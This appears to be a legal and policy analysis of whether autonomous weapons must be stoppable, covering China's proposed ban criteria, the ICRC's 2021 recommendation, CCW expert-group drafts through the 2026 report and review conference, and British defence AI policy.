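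The munition is still not acceptable, because acceptable weapons must comply with the principle of distinction between soldiers and civilians, and this one cannot. It therefore belongs to neither the acceptable nor the unacceptable class, although China presents the two as a way of sorting autonomous weapons in general.

IHL already forbids using such a munition, with or without an abort command, because its attacks would be indiscriminate. The same is true of every weapon with the fourth characteristic. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, the proposed ban would cover only weapons that are already illegal to use. It could still add to existing law by prohibiting states from building or selling them, but the 2022 paper does not specify which acts the instrument would forbid.

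### When an enemy can jam the abort link

An abort command has to reach the weapon. *CCW/GGE.1/2019/WP.7* (2019), a working paper from the CCW talks, lists what people need to intervene, including enough time and either a communication link or physical controls. Nobody can reach physical controls on a munition in the air, so stopping it depends on the link.

An enemy might jam the tank-hunting munition's link for twenty minutes of a thirty-minute flight. The termination clause seems to describe how a weapon is built. This munition has an abort function, so the clause's condition that there be "no way" to end its operation would not be met, even if the jamming lasted the whole flight. A stricter reading would consider the conditions the designers expected. If they knew the enemy would jam the link from launch to impact, the clause would apply because the abort function could not be used. The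 2022 paper does not indicate which reading is correct. It encourages "more specific evaluation criteria" for autonomy and evolution, but not for termination, and it does not specify how fast or reliable a stop command must be.

The munition fails the requirement that acceptable weapons can be suspended "at any time", because no one can suspend it for twenty minutes. Since it can be stopped at some times but not others, it fits neither of China's categories. Most munitions probably share this problem, because even with a perfect link there is a point after which it is too late to abort, as there was for the bomb at Grdelica.

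The makers could program the munition to break off its attack whenever it loses the signal. That would satisfy the termination clause, which doesn't specify who or what must end the operation, but it would not clearly satisfy the requirement that human beings can suspend the weapon. It would also let an enemy defeat the munition with a jammer, and armies want autonomy partly to prevent that. China's paper lists reducing "dependence on human and external resources" as part of autonomy's main purpose. It also tells countries to consider "the confrontation on the modern battlefields" when they choose their safeguards. A government could cite that phrase to justify a munition that keeps attacking after losing the signal.

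### Whether the ban would cover any real weapon

Kania made the main criticism within days of the 2018 paper. By its standard, she wrote, a system with a failsafe that let people shut it down after a malfunction would not count as a LAWS. Nor would a system with even limited human involvement that could tell legitimate targets from others. Banning only the few weapons that met the standard might implicitly legitimise all the others. She contrasted the paper with the Chinese military's 2011 dictionary, whose definition of an artificially intelligent weapon does not exclude one with an off switch. The dictionary defines such a weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically.

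Mako similarly argues that the 2022 version's cumulative test excludes many of the autonomous capabilities that states, including China, are now developing. Weapons with these capabilities could still fail to distinguish civilians from combatants or to assess proportionality. Qiao-Franco and Bode's *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (2023), which draws on interviews with Chinese delegates, says the definition sets "an extremely high threshold" for regulation.

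The delegates disagreed that the criterion was narrow. In a passage that the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* reproduces, they argue that rapid advances could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. This is the strongest reply to the critics, because a ban can be worth having before anyone owns the weapon. The laser protocol that China takes as its model is a precedent, since states agreed to it before armies generally used blinding lasers.

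The reply explains why a ban might cover no weapon today, but not why a weapon should need all five characteristics to be banned. Even in the future the delegates fear, a weapon with no human oversight and no stop command would escape the ban if its software did not change. A state that built a weapon with all five characteristics could add an abort command, even an unreliable one, and argue that the ban no longer applied.

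In its 2022 paper, China also defends a narrow ban by arguing that autonomy at some points in an attack does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate, and that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defences. A narrow ban leaves the other weapons to regulation. This would be reasonable if the regulation were strong, but China would let countries "decide on their own specific measures", so each government would judge for itself whether it can suspend its weapons at any time.

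In 2022, seven European states proposed a different pair of classes at the CCW talks. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6* summarises their proposal as outlawing lethal systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. This ban is wider than China's because it covers such weapons whether or not they learn or kill indiscriminately. It does not entirely avoid the problem of the stop command, though, because a government could argue that a weapon it can abort is not completely outside human control.

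China may have little to lose from a ban on weapons that no one can stop. Kania observes that Chinese military command favours centralised control and is reluctant to give even its own people much autonomy. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) likewise identify the primacy of "Party-led human control" as a principle of the domestic Chinese debate. They also find that China uses ambiguity strategically to balance international cooperation with national security.

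### The criterion in 2025 and 2026

CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons* reports that Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, recently told the UN Security Council that AI must remain under human control and spoke of preventing the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Preventing their development would go beyond the ban on use that China supported in 2018. In October 2025 the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and wanted states first to agree on what these weapons are and what the rules should cover.

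China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW that November, mentions neither the five characteristics nor the two classes. It cites China's position papers on military AI and on AI ethics as examples of earlier proposals, but not the 2022 paper on LAWS. At the REAIM summit in February 2026, the head of the Chinese delegation again called for weapon systems to remain under human control, according to a Chinese readout in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

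This does not amount to a withdrawal of the criterion. In March 2026, Mako found that the cumulative threshold was unchanged in China's contributions to the CCW's expert group through the 2025 sessions, and that China had submitted no new working papers there by early 2026. The 2022 paper therefore remains China's most detailed proposal on the subject, though the November paper discusses LAWS without repeating the criterion.

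The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the Chair's later remarks to a preparatory meeting (transcript in United Nations, 2026), so China did not block it. Shortly before the adoption, the Chair said for the record that the group's description of LAWS depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself has that capability whether or not someone can abort it. This description conflicts with the 2018 paper, which made impossibility of termination part of the definition of LAWS, but not with the 2022 paper, because China can accept a broad description of LAWS and still argue that states should ban only those with all five characteristics.

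## The Red Cross recommendation on supervision, intervention and deactivation

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants people to be able to stop every autonomous weapon that remains legal, whereas China would ban a weapon that no one can stop only if it also has four other characteristics. On 12 May 2021, the ICRC recommended that states adopt binding rules on autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2021). It had urged limits since 2015 but had left open whether they should be law, policy standards or shared practices. States have given the ICRC a mandate to protect victims of war, and it has helped to prepare several weapons treaties, but its recommendations are not binding.

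The position proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The first prohibition would make an autonomous drone that targeted individual soldiers illegal even if its operator could stop it instantly.

The recommendation would place a combination of limits on all other autonomous weapons, such as a munition that searches for tanks. These would restrict the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use, for example by keeping the weapons away from civilians. They would also require human–machine interaction that ensures "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation". Like China's suspension clause, this requirement applies whether or not the system behaves as intended, but it covers only weapons, not decision-support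 systems.

The recommendation was close to existing practice. According to the ICRC's background paper, almost all autonomous weapons in use in 2021 were supervised in real time by people who could authorise, override, veto or deactivate them as needed. The ICRC was concerned that this would change as weapons became faster and more mobile and operated in larger numbers.

### What each of the three requires

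Supervision means someone monitors what the weapon does while it operates. Intervention is any step that changes what it does, such as vetoing one strike, and deactivation ends its operation. The 2021 recommendation includes both intervention and deactivation, so a weapon whose operator could veto single strikes but never shut it down would not meet the recommendation.

ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a summary of the organisation's technical work, lists situational awareness as a condition for this kind of control, in addition to the time and communication link needed for an abort command. A map showing a munition's location is little help if the munition has misidentified a bus as an armoured carrier. To recognise such an error, the operator needs to see the target and know what the weapon should be doing. The paper distinguishes reliability, or how often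 a system fails, from predictability, or how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A weapon that rarely fails may still behave in ways its supervisor does not expect.

The communications link must carry information to the operator and commands to the weapon, so an enemy who jams it can end both supervision and the ability to abort.

The operator must also be free to act, which requires both authority and attention. An operator who has to ask headquarters for permission may act too late even with a perfect communications link. The ICRC also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own doubts, and of the "moral buffer", the distance a person feels from a killing when a machine has done part of it. Either can keep an operator from using a working stop control. The 2019 paper therefore calls supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate "absolute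 minimum requirements" but adds that they are no panacea.

Civilian engineering already has comparable rules. According to the same paper, standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars set stringent requirements for human supervision, intervention and deactivation, or for a fail-safe. However, a factory robot can usually stop where it stands, and no adversary is trying to jam its stop control.

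### The seconds available to an operator

None of these conditions helps if the weapon strikes before the operator can use them, so "timely" is the most demanding word in the recommendation. The ICRC sets no time limit. In a hypothetical case, one operator is watching a loitering munition that flies at 50 metres per second. It detects a bus 1,500 metres away and attacks at once, so it will hit after 30 seconds. In the last three seconds it is too close to turn away, so an abort command must take effect within 27 seconds of detection.

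| Event | Seconds after detection |
|---|---|
| The image reaches the operator's screen | 2 |
| The operator starts to examine it | 5 |
| The operator recognises a bus | 13 |
| The operator decides to abort | 16 |
| The munition receives the command and turns away | 18 |

The operator has nine seconds to spare. But if haze or hills prevent the munition from detecting the bus until it is 700 metres away, the munition hits after 14 seconds, and the last chance to abort comes at second 11, when the operator is still studying the picture. The link, the button and the training are the same, but the ability to deactivate is useless in this attack.

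Supervising several munitions at once can also use up the margin. Suppose the operator spends ten seconds on another munition before turning to this image. At the original distance, the abort would take effect at second 28, one second too late. A claim that a weapon can be deactivated in time therefore means little unless it includes how many weapons each person supervises.

Designers can give the operator more time by making the munition wait before it strikes. If it circled for 20 seconds after detecting a vehicle, even the operator who saw the bus late could stop it. But the army would miss some targets and lose some munitions, since a tank can move or shoot back during the wait. *Operationalising human control*, an article on the military education website Grounded Curiosity, accepts that autonomous systems may need to run at human speed.

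Pausing before firing so that a person can intervene will not work for a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, because a missile could sink the ship during the pause. The crew can still intervene by turning off automatic fire when a friendly helicopter approaches, before the gun has selected a target. For such a system, "timely" intervention has to mean intervention while the automatic mode is on. The ICRC's wording allows this reading, but it would be hard to justify for a weapon that patrols over roads, where the crew cannot see the wrong target coming.

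### "To the maximum extent feasible"

The ICRC qualified its demand when it drafted possible treaty language. Its March 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* would have states ensure supervision, timely intervention and, "where appropriate", deactivation "to the maximum extent feasible". A weapon that does not allow timely intervention and deactivation would have to be able to destroy or neutralise itself, and would also need a back-up that deactivates it once it "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was launched". The ICRC took this language from the 1996 mines protocol.

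The fallback makes sense for mines, which the ICRC regards as crude autonomous weapons and which nobody supervises over a communications link. It is much weaker for a munition that searches for tanks. If the munition attacks a bus ten minutes into a thirty-minute search, a charge set to destroy it at the end of the search would not protect the passengers. The back-up would not have disabled it either, because the search still served its military purpose. To prevent such an attack, the ICRC relies on its other limits, above all the one that keeps autonomous weapons away from civilians. If states adopted the fallback without that limit, it would stop weapons from staying dangerous for too long but give very little protection against a mistaken strike.

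The word "feasible" is also open to interpretation. A ministry that expects heavy jamming could argue that a dependable link is not feasible and fit a timer instead.

### Whether the law already requires a way to stop

It is disputed whether the duty in Article 57(2)(b) to cancel or suspend an attack implies a technical ability to stop it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which first appeared in October 2025, makes the fullest case that it does. It argues that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel continues afterwards. For users to be able to fulfil that duty, autonomous weapons "need to be designed" so that people can monitor the circumstances, intervene and deactivate them in time. Quéguiner's view that the duty binds every member of the armed forces supports this argument,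 since it would be odd to bind so many people to a duty if none of them could stop the weapon.

The ICRC's argument also depends on when an attack begins, and the paper acknowledges that views on this differ. The ICRC holds that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon. On this view, if a munition searches for half an hour, the attack lasts throughout the search, and the user must call it off at any point if it becomes apparent that the strike would be unlawful. If the attack began only when the weapon selected a target, the duty to cancel might last only seconds.

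The opposing argument applies to law a point the Defense Innovation Board made in defending a policy, that armies already use weapons they cannot call back. A missile is not considered illegal merely because its crew cannot recall it. If the crew verifies the target and weighs the likely harm before launch, and can do nothing more afterwards, it has met its legal obligations. On this view, careful limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon operates can also satisfy the law, even if nobody can recall the weapon.

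Some of the ICRC's statements support this side. Its 2024 submission accepts that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon at all stages of its use. The later paper paraphrases the duty as doing "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack, following the ICRC's study of customary law, although the treaty's sentence does not contain that qualification. The ICRC also reasons that people can legally assess an autonomous weapon's strikes only before they activate it, because the weapon selects its targets without human intervention.

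The comparison with missiles refutes the broadest claim, that every weapon must have an abort function. But it does not show that precautions before launch are enough for an autonomous weapon, because its user, unlike a missile crew, does not know which object will trigger a strike. The user would have to be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. That may be possible when the weapon operates for an hour over empty sea, but it is hardly possible on a road with traffic.

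The ICRC's most persuasive argument concerns the choice of weapon. Attackers must take all feasible precautions when choosing a weapon, and the ICRC argues that the limitations of the one they chose do not excuse a missing precaution. Suppose a unit plans to attack a target near a town and has two equally effective munitions, only one of which has a working abort link. The law may well require the unit to use that one. If jamming would make the link useless, there is no longer a reason to prefer that munition, and the unit must decide whether it can lawfully launch either.

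Existing law therefore seems to contain no general requirement that autonomous weapons have a deactivation function, though it can forbid using a weapon without one in a particular attack. The duty applies to the attacker when it chooses how to attack, and a state that has bought only weapons it cannot stop may be unable to carry out some attacks lawfully. The ICRC's request for a new treaty is consistent with this reading. In its paper, the ICRC concedes that states disagree about which limits on design follow from the present rules, and it repeats the 2024 wording, "to the maximum extent feasible", among the rules it wants states to add.

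### The working paper of August 2026

By August 2026 the CCW's expert group had a draft report containing a set of elements for a possible instrument. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called these elements a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. It asked states to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The paper does not mention supervision, intervention or deactivation by name.

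The ICRC's August paper may include supervision, intervention and deactivation by reference. In it, the ICRC insisted that the draft keep the measures on human judgement and control in paragraph 36(a) to (d), at the same level of detail. The corresponding list in the previous December's version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had five measures. The fourth was that people can deactivate the weapons in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapons have self-destruct or similar mechanisms. The fifth included the restriction to military objects, whose removal the ICRC opposed in August. If the other four measures remained in the same order, the ICRC's request covered deactivation. The order is uncertain, however, because an automatic United Nations transcript of a Turkish statement in September connects paragraph 36(d) with mission parameters, the subject of the third measure in December.

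The working paper refers readers to the ICRC's earlier legal paper for the further rules the ICRC wants, so the omission does not mean that it has retreated from them. The ICRC probably concentrated on the provisions that were missing altogether. But it did not ask for a change to "and/or" in the December wording, which lets a state choose self-destruction even when a command link would have worked. The ICRC's own proposal allows a weapon to rely on self-destruction only where timely human intervention is not feasible.

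The ICRC had also asked states to keep a paragraph requiring that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, qualities that supervisors need. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text adopted in September mentions none of them. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November, after the CCW's review conference had agreed on two more years of work without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, the ICRC said that states had missed an opportunity.

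## The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, from the 2019 principles to the 2026 elements

The expert group that received the ICRC's August 2026 paper had been meeting for nine years. The texts it agreed in 2019 and 2023 did not provide for stopping an autonomous weapon, but the Chair's draft of December 2025 did. Under that draft, states "should" ensure that LAWS "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have built-in mechanisms such as self-destruction. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that no human can stop would comply if it had such a mechanism. Deactivation was still in the draft on 1 September 2026 and is probably in the report that the group adopted by consensus at the end of that week, although accounts of the report do not confirm this.

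### The eleven guiding principles of 2019

States parties to the CCW decided to set up the group in 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. In August 2019 it agreed eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed that November. In summary, they are:

- (a) IHL applies fully to all weapon systems, including LAWS.
- (b) Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.
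- (c) Human–machine interaction, which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that its use complies with international law.
- (d) States must ensure accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control.
- (e) States must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon.
- (f) States that develop or acquire the weapons should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists will obtain them.
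- (g) Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment.
- (h) States should consider how the technology could help them comply with IHL.
- (i) Policy measures should not treat the technology as if it were human.
- (j) Policy measures should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
- (k) The CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue.

None of the 2019 principles mentions deactivating, disengaging or recalling a weapon. Principle (c) comes closest because it covers human–machine interaction, and an abort link is one form of that. But a commander's choice of a search area before launch is another, and the principle lets each state decide which form to use and at what stage.

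Principle (d) is about accountability. It implies that somebody has the authority to order an attack to stop, but a commander can be accountable for a weapon that no longer receives orders. Under principle (g), engineers who foresee that a weapon might keep attacking the wrong things should reduce that risk. An off switch is an obvious way to do so, but they could instead decide that a smaller search area is enough.

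The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is part of IHL, so principle (a) preserves it for the states bound by that duty. The principles do not add to the duty or help resolve the dispute over whether it implies a technical means of stopping. About two months after the group agreed on the principles, the Defense Innovation Board voted for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". The Board was advising a single ministry, whereas any CCW party could have blocked a principle on the subject.

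### Built-in mechanisms and the 2023 report

In March 2022, the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom proposed principles and good practices for autonomous weapons. Their proposal listed self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms, which already appeared in the law on mines.

The group met for one week in March 2022 and another in July, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). By the July meeting, it had two very different ideas to consider about stopping weapons. China wanted impossibility of termination to be one of the criteria for banning a weapon. The United States and its allies treated stopping as something engineers could build into a weapon. Armed forces can accept a built-in mechanism fairly easily, since it needs no radio link.

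Neither idea was among the measures that the group agreed by consensus in May 2023. In its 2023 report, the group recognised that control over these weapons is necessary for complying with the law. It also said that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation, and train and instruct the operators.

A limit on duration implies that something ends the operation when the time is up. In a munition, this could be a self-destruct charge or a timer that disarms the warhead. Automatic mechanisms therefore fit the 2023 list quite well, as ways of enforcing a limit that someone set before launch. People need an abort command for a different purpose, which is to end an operation that is still within its limits.

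### The rolling text and its verbs

In November 2023, the CCW's parties decided that the group should continue, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). Its next mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Delegations could therefore work on the wording without first deciding whether it would become law.

The Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a first rolling text during the second session of 2024. He later described it as a synthesis of states' proposals and the group's earlier work, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript made by speech-recognition software that is not an official record. Further versions followed, including one dated 26 November 2024 that appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental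 Experts*. Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that on 28 January 2026 the Chair explained his latest changes to observers, who include campaign groups and states outside the convention.

By then the current version of the GGE on LAWS text was dated 18 December 2025. Part III deals with deactivation. Under point 6, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" so that the use of LAWS complies with international law. Point 7 lists five measures through which states "should ensure" it. The fourth, 7.D, is that the weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" incorporate "self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanisms". Under point 8, the measures "must be taken into account" in the design, development and use of LAWS.

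The "must" in point 8 adds little, although it is stronger than the "should" in point 7. A ministry that considered an abort link, worked out the cost and left it out would have taken the measure into account, so it would satisfy point 8 and go against only point 7. It could also argue that it had achieved the necessary control in another way, because point 7 introduces its measures with "inter alia", which means the list is not exhaustive.

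In den Bosch explained the difficulty with these verbs when he removed a different paragraph on 3 September 2026. The December version of that paragraph stated that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing or acquiring LAWS that they cannot use in compliance with IHL. He told the group that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language. He thought that "should" risked watering down states' existing obligations. His explanation is in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript. By the same reasoning, using "should" for deactivation suggests that the drafters regarded it as good practice rather than an existing obligation. This gives little support to the ICRC's argument that the law already requires weapons that people can deactivate.

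### How a weapon that no human can stop would comply

Because of the words "and/or", a state can choose built-in mechanisms alone. For example, a munition might search for tanks for thirty minutes and then destroy itself with a charge. If it has no radio receiver, nobody can call it off after launch, yet it could satisfy every measure in point 7.

| Measure in the December 2025 text | How the munition could comply |
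|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations | A commander assesses the likely effects and authorises the launch |
| Effects that users can anticipate and control, for example by limiting targets, duration, area and number of engagements | It attacks only tanks, for thirty minutes, in a set area, and has one warhead |
| No significant change to mission parameters by the system without human intervention | Its software cannot change after launch |
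| Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization | The charge destroys it after thirty minutes |
| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | It stays inside the area and attacks only what it classifies as a tank |

A state that chose deactivation over a built-in mechanism might not have to give a person the means to stop the weapon. The clause requires that the weapons "can be deactivated" but does not specify by whom, so software that shut a weapon down when it strayed outside its area might qualify. "Timely" applies only to deactivation, so a self-destruct charge satisfies the clause even if it goes off long after the weapon has done harm.

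The December text does not define the built-in mechanisms either. If states borrowed the definition of self-deactivation from the 1996 mines protocol, a battery running out would count. A munition with an electric fuse that cannot fire once its only battery is flat might then comply without its makers adding anything. However, the word "incorporate" suggests a feature added on purpose.

The prohibitions in the December text would not necessarily cover the tank-hunting munition. They forbid making civilians the object of an attack. They also forbid using LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use, or whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires in the circumstances. A short search of an empty training ground for a narrow class of target could comply with all these prohibitions. The requirement to limit effects would be harder to meet near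 a road, where the lack of an abort command is a reason to doubt that the user can limit them. China proposed treating the impossibility of stopping a weapon, in combination with other characteristics, as a ground for prohibition, but the draft does not treat it as a ground either alone or in combination.

There are good reasons to allow an alternative to a human command. A torpedo far from its submarine, or a munition in an area full of jammers, may have no dependable communications link. A rule that always required a human command would in effect ban autonomous weapons in those places, and states that want to use them there would block it.

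A defender of "and/or" could also argue that point 6 limits the choice. Every measure in point 7 is a means of ensuring the "context-appropriate" control that point 6 requires, and a self-destruct timer is hardly appropriate where a radio link would work and civilians are nearby. This reading is sensible and close to the ICRC's 2024 proposal, but each government would judge for itself what was appropriate. The drafters could have removed the doubt by replacing "and/or" with "or, where that is not feasible".

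The clause's scope depends on what counts as a LAWS. The December text describes a LAWS as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. This excludes software that only proposes targets to people. On 4 September, the Chair put on record how the group understood a later version of the description. According to the United Nations transcript, he distinguished a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that personnel have identified, from a class of targets within which the system chooses, and a weapon that chooses within a class counts as a LAWS.

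A munition that searches for tanks is therefore covered, but one fired at a tank column the crew has already found apparently is not. If so, the deactivation clause would not apply to the second munition, though its crew might have just as much reason to stop it.

### Tracing deactivation through the drafts of 2026

In den Bosch circulated a new rolling text on 5 June 2026 and consulted the parties on it twice that month. On 7 July he circulated a draft final report, whose substantive part was the June text. He gave this chronology at the opening of the last session on 31 August, according to the United Nations transcript. He also circulated separate suggestions on 11 August, but told delegations that these did not revise the draft.

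The July draft included deactivation. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered to the group on 1 September, lists four components of paragraph 36. The last is the "ability to deactivate or neutralize the autonomous weapon system", which the organisation asked states to retain. The June text must also have included deactivation, since the substance of the July draft came from it. The phrase "deactivate or neutralize" may be a summary, so it is unclear whether the clause still contained "and/or".

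The order of the list also helps explain the ICRC's August request that states keep paragraph 36(a) to (d). If the ICRC followed the order of the draft, (d) was deactivation. The letters appear to have changed on 3 September, when the Chair split one of the measures in two. The measure on mission parameters, which had been third, then became (d), the letter Türkiye used for it the next day, and deactivation would have become (e).

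Presenting the main changes in the revised draft of 3 September, the Chair announced the removal of the paragraph on manufacturing and described most of his edits to the control measures as stylistic. Neither he nor the first delegations to respond mentioned deactivation. He had probably kept it, because removing a control measure would have been one of the main changes.

That evening the Chair took paragraphs 34 to 37, which contained the rules on human control and the measures for achieving it, into an informal meeting. The transcripts of the public sessions therefore do not cover the last stage of bargaining over them.

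### The objections to control

The disagreement that mattered most for deactivation was about control. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that the United States rejected the term "human control" at the March session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations replied that this wording would not do enough to protect civilians or uphold international law.

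The American wording would have removed the reason for a deactivation clause, because an officer can exercise good-faith judgement before launch and have no influence on the weapon afterwards. Control is a better basis for requiring a way to stop the weapon, because it can include the power to change what happens after launch. But "context-appropriate" control might in some situations consist only of decisions made before launch.

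Some delegations objected to such concepts because they do not appear in existing IHL. Pakistan answered that the safeguards should be judged by whether they could deal with present-day problems. The ICRC wanted the text to clarify how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and to add specific measures where these weapons raise difficulties. Deactivation is one such measure. A text that only restated the law would probably include the duty to cancel or suspend an attack but not mention equipment.

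By September, the remaining objections were mostly expressed in legal terms. The United States told the group on 3 September that the draft was a robust enough basis for further discussion, but that it needed to distinguish accurately between law and recommendations. It also noted that delegations are party to different treaties. Russia called the draft a step in the right direction that still needed fine-tuning. Switzerland considered it the minimum basis for progress and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package.

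At the preparatory meeting later that month, Russia accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with IHL, but wanted the "specific forms and methods" left to each state. A government with that view has little reason to welcome a deactivation requirement, though it could accept one that offered a choice of mechanisms. This may help explain why the December draft uses "and/or", although Russia's remarks do not mention the clause.

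### What the adopted report contains

The group adopted its report late on the last day, after the Chair had asked delegations to "stop the clock", which lets a meeting run past its deadline without officially changing the date. This is probably why he gives the date as 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

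Some evidence suggests that the final text kept the reference to deactivation. The Chair told the preparatory meeting that the agreed elements specify how people exercise control and judgement and include measures for this purpose. Human Rights Watch had asked states to keep the ability to deactivate. Its published list of what had been dropped from the final text includes the reference to ethical considerations but not deactivation. The organisation would have had good reason to complain if states had deleted it.

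This evidence is inconclusive because the list of removed passages may be incomplete. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that important paragraphs were gone and that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, but it did not identify these changes. Deactivation probably remains among the measures, but its wording in the final report is unconfirmed. The December 2025 text is the latest version whose exact wording is established.

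According to Human Rights Watch, the final version no longer refers to design and development, and Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. This omission would matter even if the clause survived intact, because a commander cannot add a radio receiver to a munition just before launching it. Unless engineers plan for deactivation, commanders may have no weapon that people can stop. The December text required states to take the measures into account during design, and a final text without that language would do less to influence what armies build.

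The report is not binding. The group recommended that the CCW's review conference endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how the group should continue. Türkiye joined the consensus only on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW holds a review conference every five years. The seventh met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and finished early the next morning. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains that campaigners had wanted the conference to give the group one year to negotiate a protocol. By the September session, 76 states had called for negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. That majority was not enough because the conference also decided by consensus.

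The parties gave the group two years to produce an instrument. According to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the United States and Russia opposed a legally binding agreement. The conference president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" and that the participants settled on "develop".

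The group can recommend a legal form for the instrument, including a binding protocol. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". The campaign Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". In News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the campaign's director warned that delaying binding rules puts civilians at risk.

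The president expected the next two years to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can only regulate. The December text puts the ability to deactivate under regulation, as one measure for ensuring control. If the instrument becomes a protocol, states could replace "should" with "shall" and make that measure binding. But if they kept "and/or", a munition with a self-destruct timer but no abort command would still comply.

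## United Kingdom policy and JSP 936

British policy requires staff to take a misbehaving AI system out of use, but it does not require engineers to build in a way of stopping one. By contrast, the American governable principle requires a means of stopping the system but does not specify when anyone must use it. The Ministry of Defence's policy statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets out five ethical principles. The ministry's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, turns these principles into instructions. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is an internal rulebook, which the ministry can rewrite.

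### Five ethical principles, without governability

The ministry drew up the principles with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, and consulted more than 100 experts over 18 months. The principles apply to every use of AI, "from battlespace to back office". In summary:

- Human-centricity: the ministry must assess a system's effects on people, including the targets of military action.
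- Responsibility: humans answer for what a system does, with "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised".
- Understanding: the people who work with a system must understand it and its output well enough for their role.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible must act in advance against unexpected or unintended harm.
- Reliability: systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure".

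Neither the principles nor the explanations that follow them mention stopping or overriding a system. The closest passage is under responsibility and concerns duty holders, the people who manage activities that could put lives at risk. They should not accept responsibility for a system unless they are satisfied that they can "exercise control commensurate with the various risks". One duty holder might refuse a drone because nobody can recall it, while another might accept it because they think a small search area is enough control. The principle also extends responsibility to "decommissioning", but that happens at the end of a system's life and need not involve a fault.

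Britain had agreed to NATO's six principles, including governability, eight months before it published its own. Responsibility, reliability and bias mitigation are in both sets, NATO's explainability resembles the British "understanding", and the British paper covers law in a separate chapter. Only governability has no British counterpart, and the paper gives no reason for leaving it out.

### Human involvement without constant supervision

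In an annex on lethal autonomous weapon systems, the Ministry of Defence says that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. It opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". The annex does not mention stopping a weapon either, so whether the policy requires that ability depends on what counts as involvement.

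The main text of the policy allows two forms of human involvement, real-time supervision and "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". Under the second form, an officer could choose the area, the duration and the type of target before launch and have no further part in the attack. A weapon with no abort command could therefore meet the policy's requirement for human involvement.

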